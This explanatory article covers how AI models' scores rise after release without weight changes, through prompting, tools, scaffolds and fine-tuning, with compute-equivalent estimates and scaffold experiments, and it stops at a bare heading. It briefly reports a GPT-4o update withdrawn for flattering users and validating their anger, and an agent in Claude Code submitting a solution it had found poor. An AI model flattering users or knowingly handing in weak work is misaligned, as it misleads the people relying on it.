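# How much AI models improve after release when their weights stay fixed

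## What can improve when a model's weights do not change

The companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do most of the training before release. The model itself may never change afterwards, but people often get more out of it over time. They find better ways to phrase requests, connect the model to a web browser or code editor, write software that lets it work for hours, or train it further themselves. The same model can then score higher on a test a year after release than it did on its first day, though the evidence conflicts on how much higher.

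A model of this kind is a network of simple units in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and so they determine how the model responds. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually with far less data and computation; a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its X-ray images. (Developers also fine-tune their own models before release, as part of a stage they call post-training.)

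*Inference* is running a model on a question or task, and *inference compute* is the computation this takes. Using more of it often produces a better answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro (June 2025) had the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer, and expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category OpenAI tested.

These improvements matter for proposals to hold AI near human level for some years while researchers work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Forbidding pretraining above some limit may not be enough to hold it there, because better prompts, tools and software could raise a model's performance well above the intended level. Many people could make such improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without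 expensive retraining* that fine-tuning for them typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, which is one reason they suggest a safety margin below any level of capability that looks dangerous.

### One bug, from prompt to fix

Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A programmer asks a coding agent, which is a model with software that lets it act on a computer, to fix the bug. This example follows the steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

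The programmer's sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. The software around the model, its *scaffold*, first assembles a much longer text, the *prompt*, which contains general instructions, a list of tools with directions for calling them, the current permissions, the folder the agent is working in and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model first outputs a request to run a command, such as a search of the shop's files for the word "delivery". The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model then outputs a request to open one of the files. A line in that file grants free delivery when the total is greater than 50, but it should say 50 or greater. On the next pass the model outputs an edit, and on the one after that a request to run the shop's tests. One test fails because the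 basket page contains the same mistake. The model outputs a second edit, the tests pass, and the model writes an ordinary message to the programmer, which ends the loop.

No weights changed. Everything specific to this shop was in the prompt, which grew with every pass. This is also why the scaffold can make so much difference. Without a tool for running tests, the agent would probably have stopped after the first edit with half the bug still in place. On a longer job, the prompt may outgrow the *context window*, the most text a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, and a poor summary could leave out the reason for an earlier edit. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the scaffold determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its notes, when checks run, how it recovers from failures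 and when it may stop. A *minimal scaffold* has little beyond the loop.

Many authors write "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that carries out the run. Because the two phases overlap in practice, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, one word is enough for both.

### Five types of enhancement

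Davidson and colleagues sorted the ways of improving a finished model into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Their examples date from 2023 and earlier, but the categories are still useful.

Tools let a model use information and computation from outside its weights. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. It then beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but it hardly improved at translation, even with the translation tool.

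Prompting changes only the model's input text. In chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before the question, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering. Scaffolding uses programs to organise the work, often across several copies of a model. AutoGPT, which became very popular in April 2023, had GPT-4 create sub-tasks, order them, store them and carry them out.

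Choosing among solutions requires a *verifier*, a program, model or person that judges whether a proposed answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem. They had fine-tuned a copy of the same model to estimate whether a solution was correct, and they used this copy to pick the one to submit. To produce training data, Haluptzok and colleagues had a model write programming puzzles and then solve them. They ran the solutions and fine-tuned the model on those that worked.

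All five could have helped with the delivery bug. The test runner was a tool. The prompt could have included an instruction to reproduce the fault before changing the code, and the scaffold could have passed the edit to a second copy of the model for review. The agent could have written ten fixes and kept one that passed the tests. Or the shop could have fine-tuned the model beforehand on its own past repairs.

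The types overlap, and a single type can include both methods that change the weights and methods that don't. A prompt leaves the weights alone, while Toolformer and the puzzle scheme needed fine-tuning, as did the verifier scheme, where fine-tuning produced the judge. Which methods need training has also changed since 2023. Codex describes its tools to the model in the prompt, so a user can add one (a weather forecast, in one of Bolin's examples) without any training. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, which was once a prompting technique. An enhancement that helped an old model a lot may therefore do little for a new one that already has it at release. Davidson and colleagues compared gains across these different tests by converting them into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement.

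### Three meanings of "the same model"

People say "the same model" has improved when describing three different situations. Only two of them involve a *fixed model*, meaning one that gets no new pretraining.

The simplest case is *frozen weights*, which nobody changes at all. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make sure they stay the same, but users of a model that runs only on its developer's servers have to rely on the developer's word. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind each model ID stay constant for as long as the ID exists, and that a new version gets a new ID. Some older short names are exceptions because they always point to the latest snapshot. Even when the weights are fixed, the company may change the safety filters and other software on its servers, which may slightly change the model's behaviour.

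Results with frozen weights can also get worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the drop to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to about 100 words, which lowered the scores of two models by 3% each in one evaluation. These changes did not affect programmers who used the same models without Claude Code.

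In the second situation, someone other than the developer fine-tunes the model. This changes the weights, but there is no new pretraining, so the model still counts as fixed. Researchers disagree about what such training does. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining (*elicitation* is any effort to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of). The essay compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then finds much of its speed in aerodynamics. It gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on its developers' tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions. Most of the pretraining was left untouched, but not all of it, so the example fits this situation slightly imperfectly.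 The essay also presents the opposing view, that fine-tuning teaches new skills, and cites a mathematics dataset on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples. Pretraining sets a ceiling on how much a fixed model can improve if fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, but that ceiling is higher and harder to locate if fine-tuning also teaches new ones.

The third situation is misleading because the developer replaces the model but keeps the product name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. OpenAI expected the effects of the April 2025 update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Silent Updates* (2026), Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented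 releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. They examined nine providers and found none that lets outsiders verify that the model on offer is the one in the published evaluations. Their term "silent update" also covers undisclosed changes that leave the weights alone, such as a new safety filter. An announced update distorts comparisons of scores over time just as much if the name stays the same, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

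A model that changes in this way is not a fixed model. Its developer may have retrained it from the pretrained base or switched to a different base, and users usually cannot tell which. These changes do not reliably improve the model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reports that 58.8% of the prompt and model combinations it tested lost accuracy when the developer updated the model.

### What counts as upward drift

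*Upward drift* is the score of the same weights with the best methods known now, minus their score with the best methods known at release. If S(w, m) is the score of weights w with method m, and M(t) is the set of methods known t months after release, then

drift(t) = max S(w, m) over m in M(t) − max S(w, m) over m in M(0).

Fine-tuning counts as a method here if it starts from w. Methods may differ greatly in how much compute they use, so a figure for drift means little without the inference budgets for both the old and new methods. Drift in this sense cannot be negative, because the old methods remain available. During Claude Code's bad weeks, users got worse results, but the best results obtainable from those weights stayed the same.

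The second term is awkward because hardly anyone tries every good method when a model is released. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a developer reports 40% with a minimal scaffold, that the best scaffold available at the time would have reached 50%, and that a new one reaches 58% a year later. The published score has risen by 18 points, but only 8 of them are drift. The other 10 were already achievable at release. They are the *elicitation gap* at release, the difference between what a model is measured to do and what it could do with the best available methods.

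Most studies measure the spread between two scaffolds on one day rather than drift over time. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models under different scaffolds and say they have too little data over time to tell how far scaffolds have improved. A spread depends as much on the weaker scaffold as on the better one, so a poor baseline can inflate it. If both scaffolds already existed when the model was released, a spread of 30 points is compatible with no drift. It does show that scaffolds matter for that model, which is a precondition for much of the drift one might expect.

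A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often overstate how well a system will do in practice because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Enhancements can widen this gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the specialist scaffolds in their data may fit their own benchmark too closely and do less well elsewhere. Such gains would count as drift on the benchmark but would not help the web shop.

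### Why percentage points mislead near the top

Scores on most tests run from 0 to 100%, but a one-point gain does not represent the same improvement everywhere on that scale. Going from 50% to 60% cuts a model's failures by a fifth, while going from 90% to 95% halves them with a gain of half as many points. A common remedy is to use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p).

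| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 9 | 19 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 94% to 95% | 15.7 | 19 | 0.19 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large as the step from 50% to 60%, and one point at 94% equals almost five points near 50%. Gundlach and colleagues convert their scores this way for the same reason. But log-odds magnify noise as well as real gains near the top. On a test of 100 tasks, the difference between 94% and 95% is one task, and if a few tasks have wrong answer keys, the last few points may reflect only those errors.

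## Gains expressed as equivalent training compute

Log-odds help compare gains from different starting scores on one test, but not gains on different tests. Ten points in school mathematics and ten points in general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as a common unit, because models trained with more of it tend to do better at nearly everything. They calculated gains in this unit from scores that other researchers had published, usually in the paper that introduced a technique, and ran no experiments themselves.

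### How the calculation works

1. Take a model whose training used compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need in order to score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If access to a web browser raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the enhancement didn't improve the score.

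Step 3 is the hardest because nobody trains a new model just to find the point at which its score equals p*. Davidson and colleagues had to use the model sizes in the original papers, often only two or three and far apart. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, C′ must be greater than the large model's compute. Dividing the large model's compute by the small one's then gives a lower bound on the gain, and most of the survey's figures are such lower bounds. Where a paper covered at least three sizes, the researchers could fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it.

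Toolformer, the tool-using model of Schick and colleagues, has 6.7 billion weights. It started from an existing model, GPT-J, whose pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer with its tools outscored GPT-3 without any on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, so on those tests

gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

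The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). This took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with seven times its training compute, which gives a gain above 7. In translation, the gain was about 1. Different developers trained GPT-J and GPT-3 on different data, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

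Six other entries show the range. The one-time compute is for fine-tuning and is expressed as a share of pretraining compute. Inference compute is expressed as a multiple of what the model used before the improvement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
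| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| WebGPT (GPT-3 with a web browser) | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data cleaning with majority voting | More than 6 on two science and school mathematics tests; more than 2,000 on two harder ones | About 10% | More than 16 times; more than 64 times on the harder tests |

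LATS is a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, runs the code the model writes and has the model reflect on failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt, even though GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the typical gain on the benchmarks relevant to each enhancement was equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the training compute. The larger gains tended to require more compute for fine-tuning or inference, so some of them partly reflect a shift of compute from training to use. The WebGPT figure measures the value of more human demonstrations of browsing, not the value of having a browser. It comes from the finding that eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model from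 13 billion to 175 billion weights did.

### From no gain to more than 2,000-fold

Much of the spread comes from differences in how much extra pretraining raises scores on each test. If a score rises by b points each time training compute grows tenfold, an enhancement that adds d points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(d/b). On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and the calculation treats that gap as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, so its gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 30 points, the same 39 points would have counted as a gain of only 20. Davidson and colleagues warn that the 400 is very uncertain because it depends on a line through two data points.

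The largest figures in the table have the same weakness. Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model, on scientific papers that kept the mathematical notation the usual cleaning strips out. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion weights beat the plain version with 540 billion, so the data supports a gain above 67. The figures over 2,000 come from adding majority voting and extending a fitted line well past the largest model in the data, which gives 2,400 on a set of university problems and 1.2 million on MATH. The survey itself describes some of these estimates as implausible. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems where increasing model size had already helped a lot, fine-tuning and majority voting together gave a gain of 6.

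A large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or that pretraining is very bad at improving that particular score. The formula failed on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, where a model with 175 billion weights did worse than one with 52 billion. The calculated gain from chain of thought was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, although chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. Many agents have no figure because a model on its own cannot play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, however much training it has had.

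A gain of 20 does not make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training compute, because more pretraining improves translation, arithmetic, programming and general knowledge together, while a calculator improves only arithmetic. Toolformer matched GPT-3 on tasks where its tools were useful but performed like a small model on other tasks. Some enhancements are broader, such as scaffolds that help a model plan and correct its errors, but their equivalent training compute is often the hardest to calculate.

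### Selection and scale

Researchers publish the techniques that worked, have reason to choose tests on which those techniques do best, and are more likely to report a comparison with a larger model if it makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest figure they could derive for each test. So "more than 26" is a lower bound for a favourable test, and the gain on an ordinary task may be well below it.

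The survey estimates the gain from chain of thought twice. The first estimate, above 9, used PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little data for its size. This made scaling look less effective than it was and chain of thought look more effective. The second used Anthropic models without that problem, and the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, all except AQuA. Those tests were also less mathematical, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a typical gain across everyday tasks could be several times smaller than the headline figures.

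Nearly all the techniques date from 2020 to 2023, and Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the model size in the original paper, so the estimates may not hold for a model much larger than GPT-3. If a gain varies with scale, its definition also becomes ambiguous, because the multiple of compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one is no longer the same as the multiple the enhanced model saves when matching a plain one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) addresses this for pretraining methods by defining the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. A method's multiplier can then seem to grow from year to year only because people are training larger models.

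Experiments confirm that gains from fine-tuning vary with model size, but they don't consistently rise or fall with it. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models on either the reasoning answers or the plain ones. On general multiple-choice tests, the reasoning model scored 6 points lower than the plain one at 0.5 billion weights and 8 points higher at 14 billion. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion weights scored 55.4%, slightly more than a plain one with 14 billion. However, reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times longer, and for the same fine-tuning compute it was usually better to train a larger model on plain answers. A developer barred from new pretraining might not have a larger model available, so the comparison at equal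 size is the relevant one here.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies small models that learned a game and then solved puzzles from it, across a thousandfold range of pretraining compute. Fine-tuning on the answers alone improved single-attempt results at every scale. With sixteen attempts, the benefit shrank as pretraining compute grew, and fine-tuning on written reasoning worked better. The benefit of extra inference compute seems to follow the opposite trend, since the UK AI Security Institute finds that newer models gain disproportionately from it.

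### Enhancements that moved into training

Several of the survey's large gains would not count as upward drift today, because new models already have them at release. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings, which produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions. Developers were doing this routinely by 2023. Step-by-step reasoning is also now built into reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that telling its reasoning models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can make results worse, and it recommends trying a prompt without examples first.

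*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models on two sets of mathematics problems. Worked examples clearly helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B but gave the stronger recent ones almost no benefit. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually had little effect on the recent models, which suggests that they were largely ignoring the examples. Part of the benefit in other people's tests arose because the marking software took the last number in the output as the answer, and the examples taught models to put it there. All the prompts still included an instruction to reason step by step, so the experiment did not test whether the recent models needed that instruction.

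*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" still helped, by an amount that depended on the model's training. On GSM8K, it raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, from 67.3% to 81.4%, and that of Mathstral, which its developers had trained for mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%. Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% or less. Developers often use such examples for the official baseline, so a new technique that reached 84% would seem to have gained about ten points, even though leaving out the examples is enough to reach 83.8%.

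Something similar may be happening to scaffolds. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours for each of 30 machine-learning competitions. GLM 5.2 won a medal in 62.5% of them in a single session with a minimal scaffold, and in 47.1% with the best of the elaborate published scaffolds. An elaborate scaffold had a higher average only with the smallest model, Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was within the margin of error. Letting the model run commands and edit files, instead of only writing text, helped more than anything else they tried. Brilliantov and colleagues think that training for agentic work has replaced much of what people used to build by hand. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training, and nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of task.

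Training can teach a model when to search the web, but the pages still have to come from outside the weights. Models are also limited in how much of a scaffold's work they can learn to do by themselves. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, used a scaffold that calls a small model (1.7 billion weights) 85 times per mathematics problem and merges the proposed solutions step by step. It scored 43.6%. When they fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of these runs and had it answer in one pass, its score levelled off near 36%. Using a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic task, longer written reasoning also closed the gap, which may be why reasoning models need less outside help.

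Older models can still benefit from a technique after developers build it into newer ones. LLaMA2-7B still benefits from worked examples, and a model frozen in 2022 had a lot to gain from the prompting methods of the next few years. A model frozen now already has many of those gains built in, so the survey probably overstates how much the same techniques could still improve it. The survey also offers little guidance on techniques not yet invented.

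### Estimates for newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole survey on current models. The closest study is *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It applied the measure to a single enhancement, training a model to reason. It fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Other pairs of models and other tests gave estimates from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

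If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, this is a roughly tenfold gain for a fixed model, since there was no new pretraining. The gain is also broader than most in the 2023 survey, as only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. But the pairings are guesses, and the curves are based on few models.

Reasoning models also think for longer, and estimates differ on how much this contributes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes about half the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to longer thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord instead measured percentage points on a mathematics test, and found that training added 6 points with the length of reasoning held equal, while reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. The different units may account for some of the disagreement. The effects of training and longer thinking are also hard to separate, because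 a model has to learn how to use a long chain of reasoning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after pretraining add a further threefold efficiency gain per year. That would be about 27-fold over three years. But the estimate covers progress across the field, including what developers do to new models before release, so any one model could improve much more slowly after its release.

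Equivalent training compute has become a less reliable unit since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less total compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, total training compute is a poor guide to how good a model is, and fine-tuning at the frontier may take far more than the 1% of training compute it took in the early examples. Very large gains may also be equivalent to pretraining runs that would need more text than exists, as Epoch AI points out in its study of reasoning models.

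## Controlled experiments that vary only the scaffold

The plain and enhanced models in the 2023 survey often differed in other ways besides the enhancement. A cleaner test is to run one model on one set of tasks and change only the scaffold. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly in 2026, and found anything from no measurable gain to a difference of nearly 40 points. The largest differences often have a specific cause, such as a missing tool or a full context window, so they are better evidence of how much a bad scaffold can hurt performance than of how much a good one can improve it.

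### METR's experiments

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. It wanted to know how much safety margin to add to a test result in case someone later got better results from the same model. It put together 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, rough numerical estimates and hard science questions.

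The experiment measured the effect of OpenAI's post-training separately from that of METR's scaffolding. In the same basic scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code, the pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. METR then improved the scaffold in three stages. It adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a copy of the model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. The final scaffold raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant, because both scores had a margin of error of 6 points. OpenAI's post-training raised the log-odds of completing a task by 2.1, and METR's scaffolding raised them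 by 0.36.

The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also left many techniques untried and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. But complexity alone didn't help. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of a simple loop called ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

By the end of 2025, many programmers believed that scaffolds had become far more important. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of that year's practical improvement to the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. It criticises METR for not testing them, though METR had tried both in 2025 without seeing major improvements. METR published a fuller comparison in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a minimal scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe,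 METR's own scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR compared *time horizons*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To check whether a difference could be due to the choice of tasks, METR recalculated both time horizons on *bootstrap samples*, which are sets of tasks drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. A clearly better scaffold would have the longer time horizon in nearly all samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

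This result is surprising because the products' developers had written much longer instructions than METR and had tuned them for their own models. A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain it. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and the result barely changed when METR gave Claude Code 32 million. But time horizon estimates are imprecise, so a moderate gain from a scaffold could easily go unnoticed. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

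The agents also worked alone, whereas people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A programmer would have told either agent to keep working. The programmers who noticed a large improvement in 2025 were working alongside their agents, so they and METR could both be right.

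### Larger differences on GAIA and SWE-bench Pro

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts planned for each of 139 questions. The first scaffold was ReAct, and the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could request changes. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then started over with the plan and the tools. The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

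This 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Nearly a fifth of Opus's attempts in its best scaffold failed to finish, almost all for this reason. Excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, and the gap falls to 14 points if they count as failures. Different tools may also account for part of the gap, because ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor.

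The two more elaborate scaffolds had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus by almost the same amount. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are better evidence that the way a scaffold organises the work can matter even when the tools are the same. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86% with the written plan and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, although the margins of error overlap.

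Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With crashed attempts excluded, this held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points in the same order. GPT-5.5, also a strong model, varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

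The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, tested several models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks from real software projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

| Model | Bare terminal | Codex | Difference | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points | 57.7% |
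| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points | 52.4% |

The difference was 25 points for the older GPT-5. Claude models did not have this trouble with the bare terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% there, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored within a fraction of a point of Anthropic's figure.

METR found no benefit from Codex for the same GPT-5. The most likely reason is that METR compared Codex with Triframe, while CAIS compared it with a scaffold that seems to suit OpenAI's models unusually badly. Entries on a public leaderboard support this explanation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. METR and CAIS also used different tasks and measures,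 so the choice of baseline may not fully explain why their results differ.

### How much scores change between identical runs

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because models choose their words partly at random. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment that ran one model in one scaffold ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from Python projects. With nothing changed, the scores differed by up to 6 points. The machines that run the tests may also affect the results, so CAIS lists the processors, memory and time limits it used.

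Many scaffold comparisons use a single run on a few dozen tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed between scaffolds by at most 2 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for MiniMax. The 8-point difference amounts to four tasks, and its uncertainty range was 0 to 18 points.

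Tokens per solved task differed far more, by about 40-fold between Goose and OpenCode, but that figure is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, yet a scaffold normally resends its instructions and the whole history every turn. Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens for the instructions and tool definitions alone in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Goose's count may therefore omit some of the resent text, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two scaffolds on 300 office and programming tasks, and OpenCode used only about a third more tokens than Goose. Liu and Han found that costs differed between scaffolds by anywhere from under 10% to fourfold, depending on the model.

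Liu and Han also compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, with four of the models, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

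Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, solved between 93.1% and 95.1% of tasks depending on the scaffold, counting only those from the larger set that it completed in all three scaffolds. This 2-point difference is as large in log-odds as the 8-point gain METR achieved in 2024, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with only 45 tasks would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

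Some differences are too large to be noise. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave two recent models 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

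Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI. GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, so which model is better depends on the scaffold. Someone who tested Claude only in PI would have underestimated it by 27 points, even with no improvement in scaffolds since.

### Causes of the large gaps

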